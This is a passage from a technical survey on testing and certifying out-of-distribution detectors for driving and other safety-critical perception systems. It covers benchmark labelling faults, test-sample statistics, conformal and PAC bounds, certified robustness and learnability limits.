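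At 10 frames per second, this small fleet produces about 13 billion frames, far too many to label. If the cars upload only the frames that the detector rejects, the engineers never see its misses. A random sample avoids this bias but contains few rare events. Engineers could add frames in which the driver braked suddenly or the radar and camera readings conflicted, because neither criterion depends on the detector's score. They can use these added frames to find faults, but not to calculate a miss rate for normal driving.

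### Known objects in foreign images

Test inputs need different labels depending on which detector requirement is being tested. To measure the miss rate in snow, testers need to know the weather in each frame. To count accepted errors, they need the true position and class of every relevant object.

Research on object detectors often uses a single label for the whole image. The common benchmark comes from the work on VOS, a detection method. It has two main models, one trained on 20 everyday classes (PASCAL-VOC) and one on driving scenes (BDD-100K). The foreign images come from two other public datasets. Researchers assume that none of these images contains an object of a known class, so they count everything the main model finds there as an error that the detector should reject.

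Wu, He and colleagues, including Cheng, tested this assumption in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2025). They ran a network that recognises over 500 classes on the 1,852 foreign images from one of the collections, Open Images. It found 220 known objects in 104 of the images (5.6%). These objects made up 12.75% of the everyday model's detections and 13.77% of the driving model's. The paper's summary gives the share as "up to 13%" of the objects in the test sets, but 12.75% and 13.77% are shares of the detected objects. Both are also approximate, because a network counted the known objects and the paper gives the same count for both models, although their classes differ.

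In this benchmark, FPR95 is the miss rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary objects. Suppose the main model makes 1,000 detections in the foreign images, and 100 of them are real cars, correctly recognised. The detector accepts 95 of these cars and misses 360 of the 900 foreign objects. Its true miss rate is 40%, but the benchmark also counts the 95 accepted cars as misses, which gives 455 in 1,000, or 45.5%. When Wu and colleagues removed the faulty images, the measured FPR95 fell by 9.85 percentage points for the everyday model and 5.58 for the driving model.

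The fault made the published scores too pessimistic, and it could also lead a team to choose a detector that discards road users. A benchmark with this fault penalises a detector for accepting a correctly recognised car and rewards it for rejecting a real pedestrian. The distortion grows as the main model improves, because a better model finds more of the known objects.

The reverse fault, foreign objects in the ordinary images, leads engineers to set a looser threshold. Suppose the main model mistakes a camel for a horse and the detector correctly rejects the detection. If the camel has no label, this rejection counts as a false alarm. With 1,000 detections and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, 30 such cases use up 30 of the 50 permitted alarms. Engineers then have to loosen the threshold until only 20 of the 970 genuine objects, about 2%, trigger an alarm, which lets more foreign objects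 through. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the driving images and 8.7% of the everyday images contain at least one foreign object. The share of images with false detections is smaller, because the main model ignores many foreign objects.

Unusual examples of known classes have a similar effect. Some oddly shaped or coloured birds received higher scores than most foreign objects. Removing these outliers lowered the miss rate of a nearest-neighbour detector from 54% to 45%. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because Wu and colleagues had also used the nearest-neighbour technique to select the outliers. They recommend reporting results with and without outliers. For a safety requirement, only the result with outliers should count, because an unusual example, such as a road worker in strange clothing, still belongs to its class.

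Montoya and colleagues inspected the benchmark's foreign images by hand and found unlabelled people, and dining tables with labels only on the cutlery, glasses and food. They also found that the main model detected nothing in up to 59% of the images in one part of the benchmark. The detector never ran on those images, so the published scores for that part exclude them, and a score does not fall when the main model overlooks an object such as a camel on the road. Montoya and colleagues therefore add measures that compare the detections with the labelled foreign objects, including the share of these objects that the system mistakes for a known class.

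Both groups built cleaner test sets. Montoya and colleagues checked each candidate image themselves, which left 908 to 1,873 images per set. Wu and colleagues used a network to discard any image in which it detected a known class, with an optional human check. Their method takes less human effort, but an image stays in the "foreign" set if it contains a pedestrian that both this network and the main model miss. Anyone preparing a safety case should at least inspect a random sample of the images the network kept and report how many contain a known class.

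### Do generators produce valid tests?

Test generators alter or create images until the main model gives a wrong answer. They usually start from an image with a known label and assume that small changes leave the label intact. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption for five generators and three kinds of image, with the help of 220 people. The researchers call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two disagreed about its validity.

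They also ran two automatic validators, which are themselves OoD detectors that use an autoencoder. Overall these accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people in 78% of cases. The averages hide large differences, as these results for one of the validators, DAIV, illustrate:

| Generator and images | Valid according to DAIV | Valid according to people | Original label kept, among valid images |
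|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz (alters pixels), handwritten digits | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepXplore (alters pixels), handwritten digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Sinvad (uses a generative network), house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus (edits a vector drawing), house numbers | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, everyday photographs | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The images from Sinvad look like real house numbers, but most show a different digit from the original image. If a 5 has become a 1 and the main model classifies it as a 1, the model is correct. A tester who kept the old label would wrongly count it as an error when the detector accepts this output.

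The validators' mistakes are direct evidence about OoD detectors. DeepXplore often changed the black background of the handwritten digits. People agreed on 93 of its 100 images, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones. With everyday photographs, DAIV accepted everything, including incoherent patchworks that people did not recognise as anything. Riccio and Tonella explain that DAIV's autoencoder had learned enough small-scale features from the varied photographs to rebuild almost any image.

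These results cast doubt on the finding by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, that an average of 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid. They judged validity with an autoencoder, and their work produced the validator DAIV. People accepted every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed, but DAIV rejected most of them, so 42% may well be too high.

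Their finding about coverage depends less on the exact share. Neuron coverage is the percentage of a network's neurons that at least one test activates beyond a set level. In one small network, 100 valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons. Adding 100 invalid tests raised coverage to 80.8%, although the added tests had little relevance to how well the network did its job.

Dola and colleagues therefore propose distribution-aware testing, in which the generator searches for images that cause an error and are probable under a model of the training data. This suits the main model but is only partly suitable for an OoD detector. Such tests can reveal false alarms and errors on familiar-looking inputs, but the search avoids the unfamiliar inputs that the detector should reject. A detector's test set also needs invalid images, labelled as invalid.

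*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of generative model on five tasks, using 364 human assessments. Simple models were sufficient for digits, but newer diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produced more valid tests for complex photographs. People still had to judge validity. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also uses assessors to rate realism, and counts the images on which they cannot decide whether the label is still right. That count is useful when testing a detector, because images that confuse people are poor evidence of either a miss or a false alarm.

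All these generators search for errors in the main model. To test a detector, engineers would have to make them search for images that the main model gets wrong and the detector accepts.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A test set can be large and still contain no fog at night. Engineers can check for such gaps by listing the attributes of the ODD and their values. If a car's ODD has four weather conditions, three lighting conditions, five road types and two lens states, there are 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 combinations, and every further attribute multiplies the number.

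Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values occurs together in some test. There are 71 such pairs here. The 20 pairs of weather and road each need their own test, so fewer than 20 tests cannot be enough. Twenty are in fact sufficient:

1. Number the weather from 0 to 3 (clear, cloudy, rain, fog), the roads from 0 to 4, the light from 0 to 2 (day, dusk, night) and the lens 0 or 1 (dirty, clean).
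2. Write one test for each pair of weather and road, and add the two numbers.
3. Divide the sum by 3 and use the remainder for the light. Divide it by 2 and use the remainder for the lens.

For example, fog on road 2 gives 3 + 2 = 5. The remainders are 2 and 1, so this test takes place at night with a clean lens.

Only one of the 20 tests has fog at night, and its lens is not dirty. A detector could therefore fail when fog, night and a dirty lens occur together and still pass every test. There are 154 combinations of three values, and 20 tests can include at most 80 of them. Covering all 154 takes at least 60 tests.

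*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a general version of this measure, k-projection coverage, where k is the number of attributes to combine. Software can suggest which combination to add next, but it may suggest sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so engineers have to decide whether a combination is likely enough to be worth collecting. Some combinations are impossible because attributes can depend on each other. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a car's smallest turning radius, which depends on its speed. Engineers should record why they exclude a combination, because otherwise the exclusion looks the same as a gap in the data.

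Test inputs for a detector should also include values outside the ODD, such as snow, and testers should introduce these one at a time. If a frame contains both snow and an unfamiliar vehicle, the detector may reject it because of the snow, and testers can't tell whether it would have accepted the vehicle alone.

Even full pairwise coverage leaves much untested. "Fog" can mean visibility of 50 m or 500 m, and one frame per pair is far too few to estimate a miss rate. Single frames also omit transitions, such as a car leaving a tunnel into low sun. Above all, the list contains only attributes that somebody thought of. Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs will remain untested and propose a runtime monitor to catch them. This is reasonable when testing the main model, but it does not solve the problem when testing the monitor itself.

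Sahu and Carlan also judge new test data by whether it lowers measured performance, because good tests expose defects. Engineers need a separate sample, drawn without regard to difficulty, to estimate the rates in the safety case.

### Keeping the data apart

A detector needs three separate sets of data, for training, for setting the threshold and for the final test. A random split of the frames does not keep them apart, because successive frames are almost identical and would end up in different sets. The following rules prevent this and some less obvious leaks:

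- **Split by drive.** All frames from one drive belong in the same set. Where possible, the test drives should also use other roads and dates.
- **Remove duplicates before splitting.** Christensen and colleagues merge operating records that lie within the resolution of the measuring equipment, but keep a count of how many they merged. Without this count, engineers would lose track of how common each condition is.
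- **Reserve some kinds of foreign object for the test.** Wu and colleagues had a driving model that mistook horses for pedestrians. After they trained it on 100 images of horses, the number of false pedestrians in about 900 other horse images fell from over 1,000 to about 300. This shows that the repair worked for horses, but it is no evidence about animals that the model has never seen. In their main experiments they therefore tested on different classes from those used in training.
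- **Treat threshold data as part of the design.** The two validators in the study by Riccio and Tonella had very similar networks, but one had a threshold set with foreign images and the other did not. They accepted 51% and 99% of the same altered house numbers. The networks' training also differed, so the threshold data may not explain the whole gap.
- **Check what the tools have learned.** If a generator learned from the detector's training images, its output will tend to look familiar to the detector. A pretrained network may also have learned from the public images that engineers want to use as foreign.

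Hodge and colleagues require that developers have access only to the training set while the model is learning, and that independent testers verify the model before deployment. The same arrangement suits a detector. If the detector fails a test and the developers adjust its threshold in response, they have used the test set for development, so the testers need new data for the next attempt.

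## How much confidence can tests and proofs give?

A test on a finite sample can support a claim such as "with 95% confidence, the detector misses fewer than 5% of snowy frames". This takes as few as 59 inputs if they are independent, but the frames a car records are not. Most mathematical proofs either guarantee a limit on false alarms or cover only small changes to an image already known to be foreign, so they cannot replace a test on foreign inputs.

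### From a limit to a number of test inputs

Suppose the hazard analysis allows a miss rate of at most 0.05 in snow. Testers start from the opposite hypothesis, that the miss rate p is 0.05 or more, and look for a result that would be unlikely if this were true. A detector with miss rate p rejects n independent snowy frames in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers therefore need

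$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With a limit of p = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 frames without a miss are enough. A limit of 0.001 requires 2,995 frames, and for small limits the number is roughly 3/p. The 95% confidence means that a detector that exceeds the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this detector meets the limit.

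A test that allows no misses is hard on good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the limit, would pass only 30% of the time, because 0.98⁵⁹ is about 0.30. Testers can allow some misses if they use more frames. For one permitted miss the condition is

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05,$$

which takes 93 frames. Each row below demonstrates a miss rate under 0.05 with 95% confidence.

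| Misses allowed | Independent frames needed | Chance that a detector with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 8 | 286 | 88% |

Testers have to choose the row before testing. Suppose a team plans for 59 frames, finds one miss and then adds 34 frames to reach 93. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 5% passes this procedure 7.5% of the time, because it has two chances.

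Each named condition outside the operational design domain (ODD) needs its own test. If a detector passes the tests for ten conditions, a team can still claim with 95% confidence that it meets all ten limits, because a detector that breaks any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test. But a detector with a 2% miss rate in every condition has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing ten zero-miss tests, so a team with many conditions needs the larger samples.

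The same arithmetic applies to the other limits. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted outputs is wrong, testers need to check about 3,000 accepted outputs against known true answers and find no errors.

### Why 59 frames mislead

At 10 frames per second, 59 consecutive frames last about six seconds. If the detector rejects the first, it will very probably reject the rest, because they show almost the same scene. In the extreme case, the 59 frames count as a single input, and the bound shows only that the miss rate is below 95%.

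Statisticians estimate this loss with a correlation ρ, which measures how strongly misses within the same drive go together. If each drive contributes m frames, n frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the invented lane-centring example, the detector accepted 210 of 3,000 frames outside the ODD, or 7%, against a limit of 10%. If the frames were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 7.8%, and the detector would pass. Now suppose that they came from 30 drives with 100 frames each, and that ρ is 0.5. They are then worth only about 59 independent frames, the upper bound rises above 12%, and the test no longer demonstrates the limit. Recording 1,000 frames on each of the same drives would raise the effective number from 59 to 60.

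Testers can avoid most of the dependence between frames by taking one frame per drive, or by counting drives instead of frames. If they count drives, 59 snowy drives without a missed frame would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of snowy drives contain a miss, which is much stricter than the same limit on frames. Even drives can be dependent, for example if they all took place in the same snowstorm.

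Setting a detector's threshold on the test data can also give false confidence. If engineers set it so that exactly 50 of 1,000 snowy frames get through, and report a miss rate of 5% from those frames, the true miss rate on new frames from the same source will be above 5% about half the time. Choosing among several detectors on the test data is worse. If 20 candidates each have a miss rate of 5% and fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one has no misses on 59 frames, and the team would select that one and report that it passed.

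The bound holds only for the population the testers sampled. Even within that population, a detector with a low average miss rate may still miss every instance of a particular condition, such as snow at night.

### A failure rate of one in a billion

In aviation, a critical function must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems against a similar limit. A regulator would set the permitted failure probability, and the developer would show by sampling that the system meets it. They state that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples are needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, but they don't give the number.

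For n independent observations between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more to e^(−2nt²). Even if the test finds no failure at all, t has to be 10⁻⁹, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\,(10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

A million cars recording 10 frames per second, day and night, would need about 7,300 years to collect this many. The zero-failure bound requires only ln 100 / 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ samples. The same fleet would record these in under eight minutes, but the frames would be far from independent, and somebody would have to check each one.

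The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including those that vary widely, and does not use the fact that an indicator of a very rare failure is almost always zero. At 10⁻⁹, the bound would rule out every system. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough.

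Both numbers are also too low for the aviation target, which is a rate per hour. If each of the 36,000 frames in an hour is a separate chance to fail, the permitted failure rate is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame, and even a test with no failures would need 1.7 × 10¹⁴ frames to demonstrate it.

The sampling tool RoMA estimates the probability of rare failures without observing them. It makes many randomly altered copies of an image and records the highest confidence that the model gives to a wrong class on each copy. It then fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates the failure probability from the tail. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, where a realistic sample contains no values, so checking that the data look normal can't confirm the fit there. Levy and Perl report that RoMA differed from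 exact calculations by less than 1% on small networks, and by 0.17% in a check on a language model. That is accurate for ordinary error rates, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

Their certificate excludes out-of-distribution inputs, which they leave to a runtime monitor. The monitor's miss rate therefore needs evidence of its own.

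### Certainty from perturbed copies

Engineers can test the limit on uncertain outputs with Cheng and colleagues' certainty check. The main model must give the same answer for many copies of an input, each with a small random change of at most a chosen size Δ. If all 100 of 100 copies agree, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of such changes alter the answer.

They connect this to randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial attacks that can turn such samples into a proof. Smoothing replaces the model's answer with a vote. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent class. If that class wins a share of at least p_A of all possible noisy copies, with p_A above one half, no change to the image shorter than

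$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. For p_A = 0.97 and σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, R is about 0.19. Turning one grey pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so the proof covers a faint disturbance of the whole picture but not a single dead pixel.

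This proof doesn't cover the certainty check, because the check tests the original model and not the vote. If one in a million nearby images causes an error, 100 random copies have only a 0.01% chance of including such an image. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their own sampling can also miss a narrow but catastrophic region of failures.

A model can also be consistently wrong. If it mistakes a snowdrift for a pedestrian, it may do so on all 100 copies of the image, and the copies alone would make it look certain. Cheng and colleagues propose checking the correct label as well, so testers would notice the error in labelled data. Random pixel changes are also a poor imitation of fog, or of the same pedestrian standing half a metre further left.

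The result depends heavily on Δ. If Δ is small enough, the model counts as certain on almost every input. Engineers could base Δ on the camera's measured noise, which would at least give Δ a physical meaning.

### PAC bounds from ordinary data

A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound has the same form as a test result: with confidence 1 − δ, an error rate is below ε. In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) tried to bound the rate at which a detector mistakes out-of-distribution images for in-distribution ones.

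Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to a point and also learns a Gaussian distribution θ for the points of ordinary images. Constraints based on held-out ordinary images mark out a region, and the detector accepts an image if its point lies inside. Prashant and Easwaran consider it infeasible to learn and sample the distribution of foreign images. Instead, they draw N points from θ and count how many, r, violate the constraints. They then apply a theorem from scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on probabilities with many sampled conditions. Since their problem has a single variable to optimise, the theorem requires

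$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives N = 59 with no violations and N = 93 with one. The calculation is the same as in the hypothesis test above, but the samples now represent ordinary images, so a violation is a false alarm.

The theorem therefore limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that accepts every image has no violations, but it misses every foreign image. Prashant and Easwaran want to bound the probability that an accepted image is familiar, but the samples only show the probability that the detector accepts a familiar image. If 1,000 of 10,000 images are foreign and the detector accepts everything, it accepts 100% of the familiar images, but only 90% of the accepted images are familiar. To calculate the second percentage from the first, engineers would need to know how common foreign images are and what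 fraction of them the detector accepts, which is the miss rate they were trying to find.

None of the three assumptions closes this gap, because all three concern familiar data. The held-out images must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The training data must come from the same distribution as the source they represent, and the data must contain regularities that a model can learn. Prashant and Easwaran also checked their guarantee on images from the driving simulator CARLA, but the result holds only for those particular foreign images.

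Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guaranteed detection rate for systems that learn by trial and error. Their detector learns which state usually follows which, and flags transitions it reconstructs badly. They set its threshold using only transitions from the training environment, so this guarantee has the same gap. They report up to 17% better detection than earlier methods. That result is a reason to consider the detector, but it does not support the guarantee.

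### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods make the limit on false alarms precise, whatever score the detector uses. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare the score of a new input x with the scores of n ordinary calibration inputs that the detector didn't use in training. If a higher score s means a stranger input, the p-value is

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs } X_i \text{ with } s(X_i) \ge s(x)}{n+1}.$$

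If 19 of 999 calibration frames are at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A detector that rejects inputs with p-values up to 0.05 would reject this frame. The theorem is that if a new input x comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs and is independent of them, the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most α. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 of them.

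This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but a project has only one. For a continuous score, the actual false alarm rate with a given set follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{false alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

With 100 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, there is about a 5.5% chance that the true rate is above 0.15. With 1,600 inputs, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 0.12. With 1,600 inputs and α = 0.01, however, there is still about a 3% chance that it is above 0.015.

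Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values so that they are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector then rejects fewer inputs, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

Shared calibration data also cause errors when engineers combine p-values from many inputs, for example to decide whether a batch is ordinary. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, assumes that they are independent, but an unlucky calibration set shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues prove that with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, and large numbers of both, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.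 Bates and colleagues also derive a correction.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) combines conformal scores over a sliding window of frames for an emergency braking system in CARLA. In simulated rain, the detector raised very few false alarms and reacted within a second. But consecutive frames are not independent, so engineers have to measure the window's false alarm rate on complete drives.

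The theorem doesn't limit how often the detector misses out-of-distribution inputs. If the score is a random number, the detector still rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, as guaranteed, but it also rejects only 5% of out-of-distribution inputs and misses the other 95%. *Principled OOD Detection via Multiple Testing* uses conformal p-values to combine several scores, and its guarantee likewise limits only how often the detector wrongly rejects ordinary inputs.

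Engineers can use the same mathematics to get a guarantee about misses if they calibrate on foreign inputs. For example, they could take 59 independent snowy frames and set the threshold at the lowest score among them, so that the detector rejects all 59. The probability that the true miss rate for snow is above 5% is then 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This is an exception to the rule against tuning and testing on the same data, and it works only if the engineers fixed the scoring method and the rule for choosing the threshold before seeing the frames. The guarantee applies only to the kind of snow in the sample, and it does not limit false alarms. One snowy frame with an ordinary-looking score can lower the threshold so far that the detector rejects much of normal driving.

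### Proofs around a given image

Certified detection covers infinitely many inputs at once, but all of them lie close to an image already identified as foreign. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) use the main model's confidence as the detector's score. For a given foreign image, they calculate the highest confidence the model could have if every pixel changed by up to ε.

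They do this with interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, the image has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. The neuron's value is 0.7 for the original image and can range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. These limits become the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer gives an upper bound on the confidence. The bound is always valid, but it can be far too high because the calculation ignores that some extreme values cannot occur together.

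The bounds are useless for an ordinary network, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to keep them low on a large collection of out-of-distribution images. One such network sorts images into ten classes of everyday object. Its confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee is provably below 22.7% as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.01, which is about two and a half levels on a scale of 256 brightness levels. With ten classes, a confidence of 10% would mean complete uncertainty.

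They also calculate a guaranteed AUROC, which compares the confidence on unaltered familiar images with the upper bounds for the foreign ones.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Radius | AUROC without changes | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Everyday objects | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| Everyday objects (bounds enforced on 80% of foreign training images) | Other everyday objects | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
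| Everyday objects (bounds enforced on all of them) | Other everyday objects | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.542 |

The guarantee is strong for house numbers, which look nothing like the out-of-distribution images. For everyday objects, enforcing the bounds on more of the training images improves the guarantee but makes the detector worse on unaltered images. The out-of-distribution training set contains some pictures of the familiar classes, and the network can only become less confident on these by becoming less confident about familiar objects in general.

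A widely used method without guarantees reached 0.924 on the same everyday objects, but an attack within the radius reduced this to 0.110. Surviving known attacks is weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack may follow. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with better attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. In 2020, the same three researchers had reported almost no loss of accuracy from certified training, but a year later they described the existing method as hard to train and harmful to accuracy, and proposed a different classifier to avoid these problems.

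The proof assumes that no pixel changes by more than the radius, but snow, fog and a shifted camera change many pixels by far more. Later methods cover more networks or disturbances. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection within a Euclidean distance of an image for any network architecture, without additional training. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* addresses rotation and lighting, which are more relevant to a vehicle than arbitrary pixel changes.

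A certificate for one photograph of a chimpanzee still gives no guarantee for a different photograph, but engineers can combine certificates with a statistical test to draw conclusions about other images. If they draw 59 independent snowy frames and prove that the detector rejects each one under every change within the radius, they have 95% confidence that the same holds for more than 95% of snowy frames.

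### When no algorithm can learn the boundary

A better algorithm would not close these gaps, because, as the proof by Garov and Chaudhuri showed, none can learn from ordinary data alone to reject every kind of foreign input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, had already proved such limits both for data that overlap and for data that do not. They call detection learnable if some algorithm A, trained on n ordinary examples S, comes ever closer to the best available detector as n grows:

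$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[R_D(A(S))\bigr] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

Here H is the set of detectors that the algorithm can produce, and R_D(h) is the average loss of detector h on a mixture D of ordinary and foreign inputs. The loss also counts wrong labels for ordinary inputs. The same ε(n) must apply to every mixture considered.

Their impossibility theorem for overlapping data applies when some inputs could be either ordinary or foreign, and H contains detectors that handle ordinary inputs almost perfectly and others that handle foreign inputs almost perfectly. For example, a plain grey frame may show fog or a concrete wall. Suppose that 10% of ordinary frames and 50% of foreign frames look like this. If 1% of 10,000 frames are foreign, 990 of the grey frames are ordinary and 50 are foreign, so the detector should accept them. If half of the frames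 are foreign, 500 of the grey frames are ordinary and 2,500 are foreign, so it should reject them. The training data contain only ordinary frames and are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't reliably produce the right detector for each.

Detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data never overlap. This happens when the set of available detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, which is usual for neural networks), some detectors in the set can accept infinitely many inputs, and at least one detector rejects each input. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks and several common confidence scores, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

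Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. An algorithm could succeed by memorising the ordinary images and rejecting all others, but no data set could contain enough ordinary images for this.

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, one of which again relies on a minimum distance τ between ordinary and foreign inputs. With finitely many ordinary distributions, out-of-distribution detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector can perform close to the best possible on both the ordinary data and all possible foreign data. Fang later extended the theory to AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come only from measuring performance by average loss. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive if the number of samples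 needed may differ from case to case. This helps less with assurance, because engineers who don't know which case they face can't tell whether they have enough data.

These theorems concern unfamiliar classes, so they don't directly cover familiar objects in snow. They also rule out only algorithms that must work for every mixture in a broad family. Engineers can still measure a miss rate for a named condition, but they cannot derive one for all foreign inputs from ordinary data alone. Any such claim needs foreign examples or a justified assumption about how foreign inputs differ from ordinary ones.

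### Combining several pieces of evidence

A safety case usually contains several imperfect pieces of evidence about the same limit. Cheng and colleagues propose combining the confidence in each using Dempster-Shafer theory. For each piece of evidence, they divide a total mass of 1 among the claim, its opposite and "unknown".

Suppose the claim is that the detector meets its miss-rate limit for snow. Based on a winter road test, the engineers assign 0.8 to the claim and 0.2 to "unknown". Based on a simulation, they assign 0.6 and 0.4. If the test and the simulation are independent, the combined mass for "unknown" is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which leaves 0.92 for the claim.

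Contrary evidence lowers the mass of 0.92 assigned to the claim. If a customer's recording suggests that the detector misses wet snow, the engineers might assign 0.3 against the claim and 0.7 to unknown. The conflicting mass is then 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.276. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the remaining masses by 1 − 0.276 = 0.724, so the mass for the claim becomes 0.92 × 0.7 / 0.724, or about 0.89.

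The starting values are the weak point because they are judgements. The 95% confidence from a hypothesis test can't be used directly as a mass of 0.95, because the test assumes that the labels are correct and the sample is representative.

The rule also assumes that the sources of evidence are independent. The road test and the simulation may share a camera model, a labelling rule for snow, and engineers who overlooked wet snow in both. In the worst case, the simulation is wrong whenever the road test is, so it adds nothing to the 0.8. If a team enters the same road test ten times as separate evidence, the mass for unknown falls to 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, without any new information. Unless engineers can show that two pieces of evidence would fail for different reasons, they should claim only the larger value, here 0.8.

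## How much risk do detectors remove in experiments?

In a runway-detection experiment published in April 2026, three monitors together stopped about half of the main model's errors, but they also rejected 39% of its correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have stopped about 41% of the errors. Results from simulated driving look better, partly because the researchers counted predicted failures rather than prevented accidents. The risk a detector appears to remove depends heavily on what the researchers count as harm, which AUROC, the usual benchmark score, does not include.

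### What AUROC leaves out

The number of wrong outputs a system accepts depends on how well the detector ranks inputs, which AUROC measures, but also on the threshold and on how often the main model is wrong. A detector that misses 10% of the main model's errors can have the same AUROC whether the model is wrong on 1% of inputs or on 30%. The system accepts one wrong output per 1,000 inputs in the first case and 30 in the second.

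An early driving study illustrates the effect of the threshold. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained several detectors on images of normal driving in a simulator. They set each threshold with the same statistical rule, which aimed at a false alarm rate of 5% in normal driving. Then they counted how many crashes and departures from the road each detector predicted. Two of the detectors had almost the same AUROC:

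| Detector | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarm rate in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that rebuilds each image | 0.924 | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% |
| Recurrent network that predicts each image from earlier ones | 0.915 | 50 of 513 (10%) | Almost 0% |

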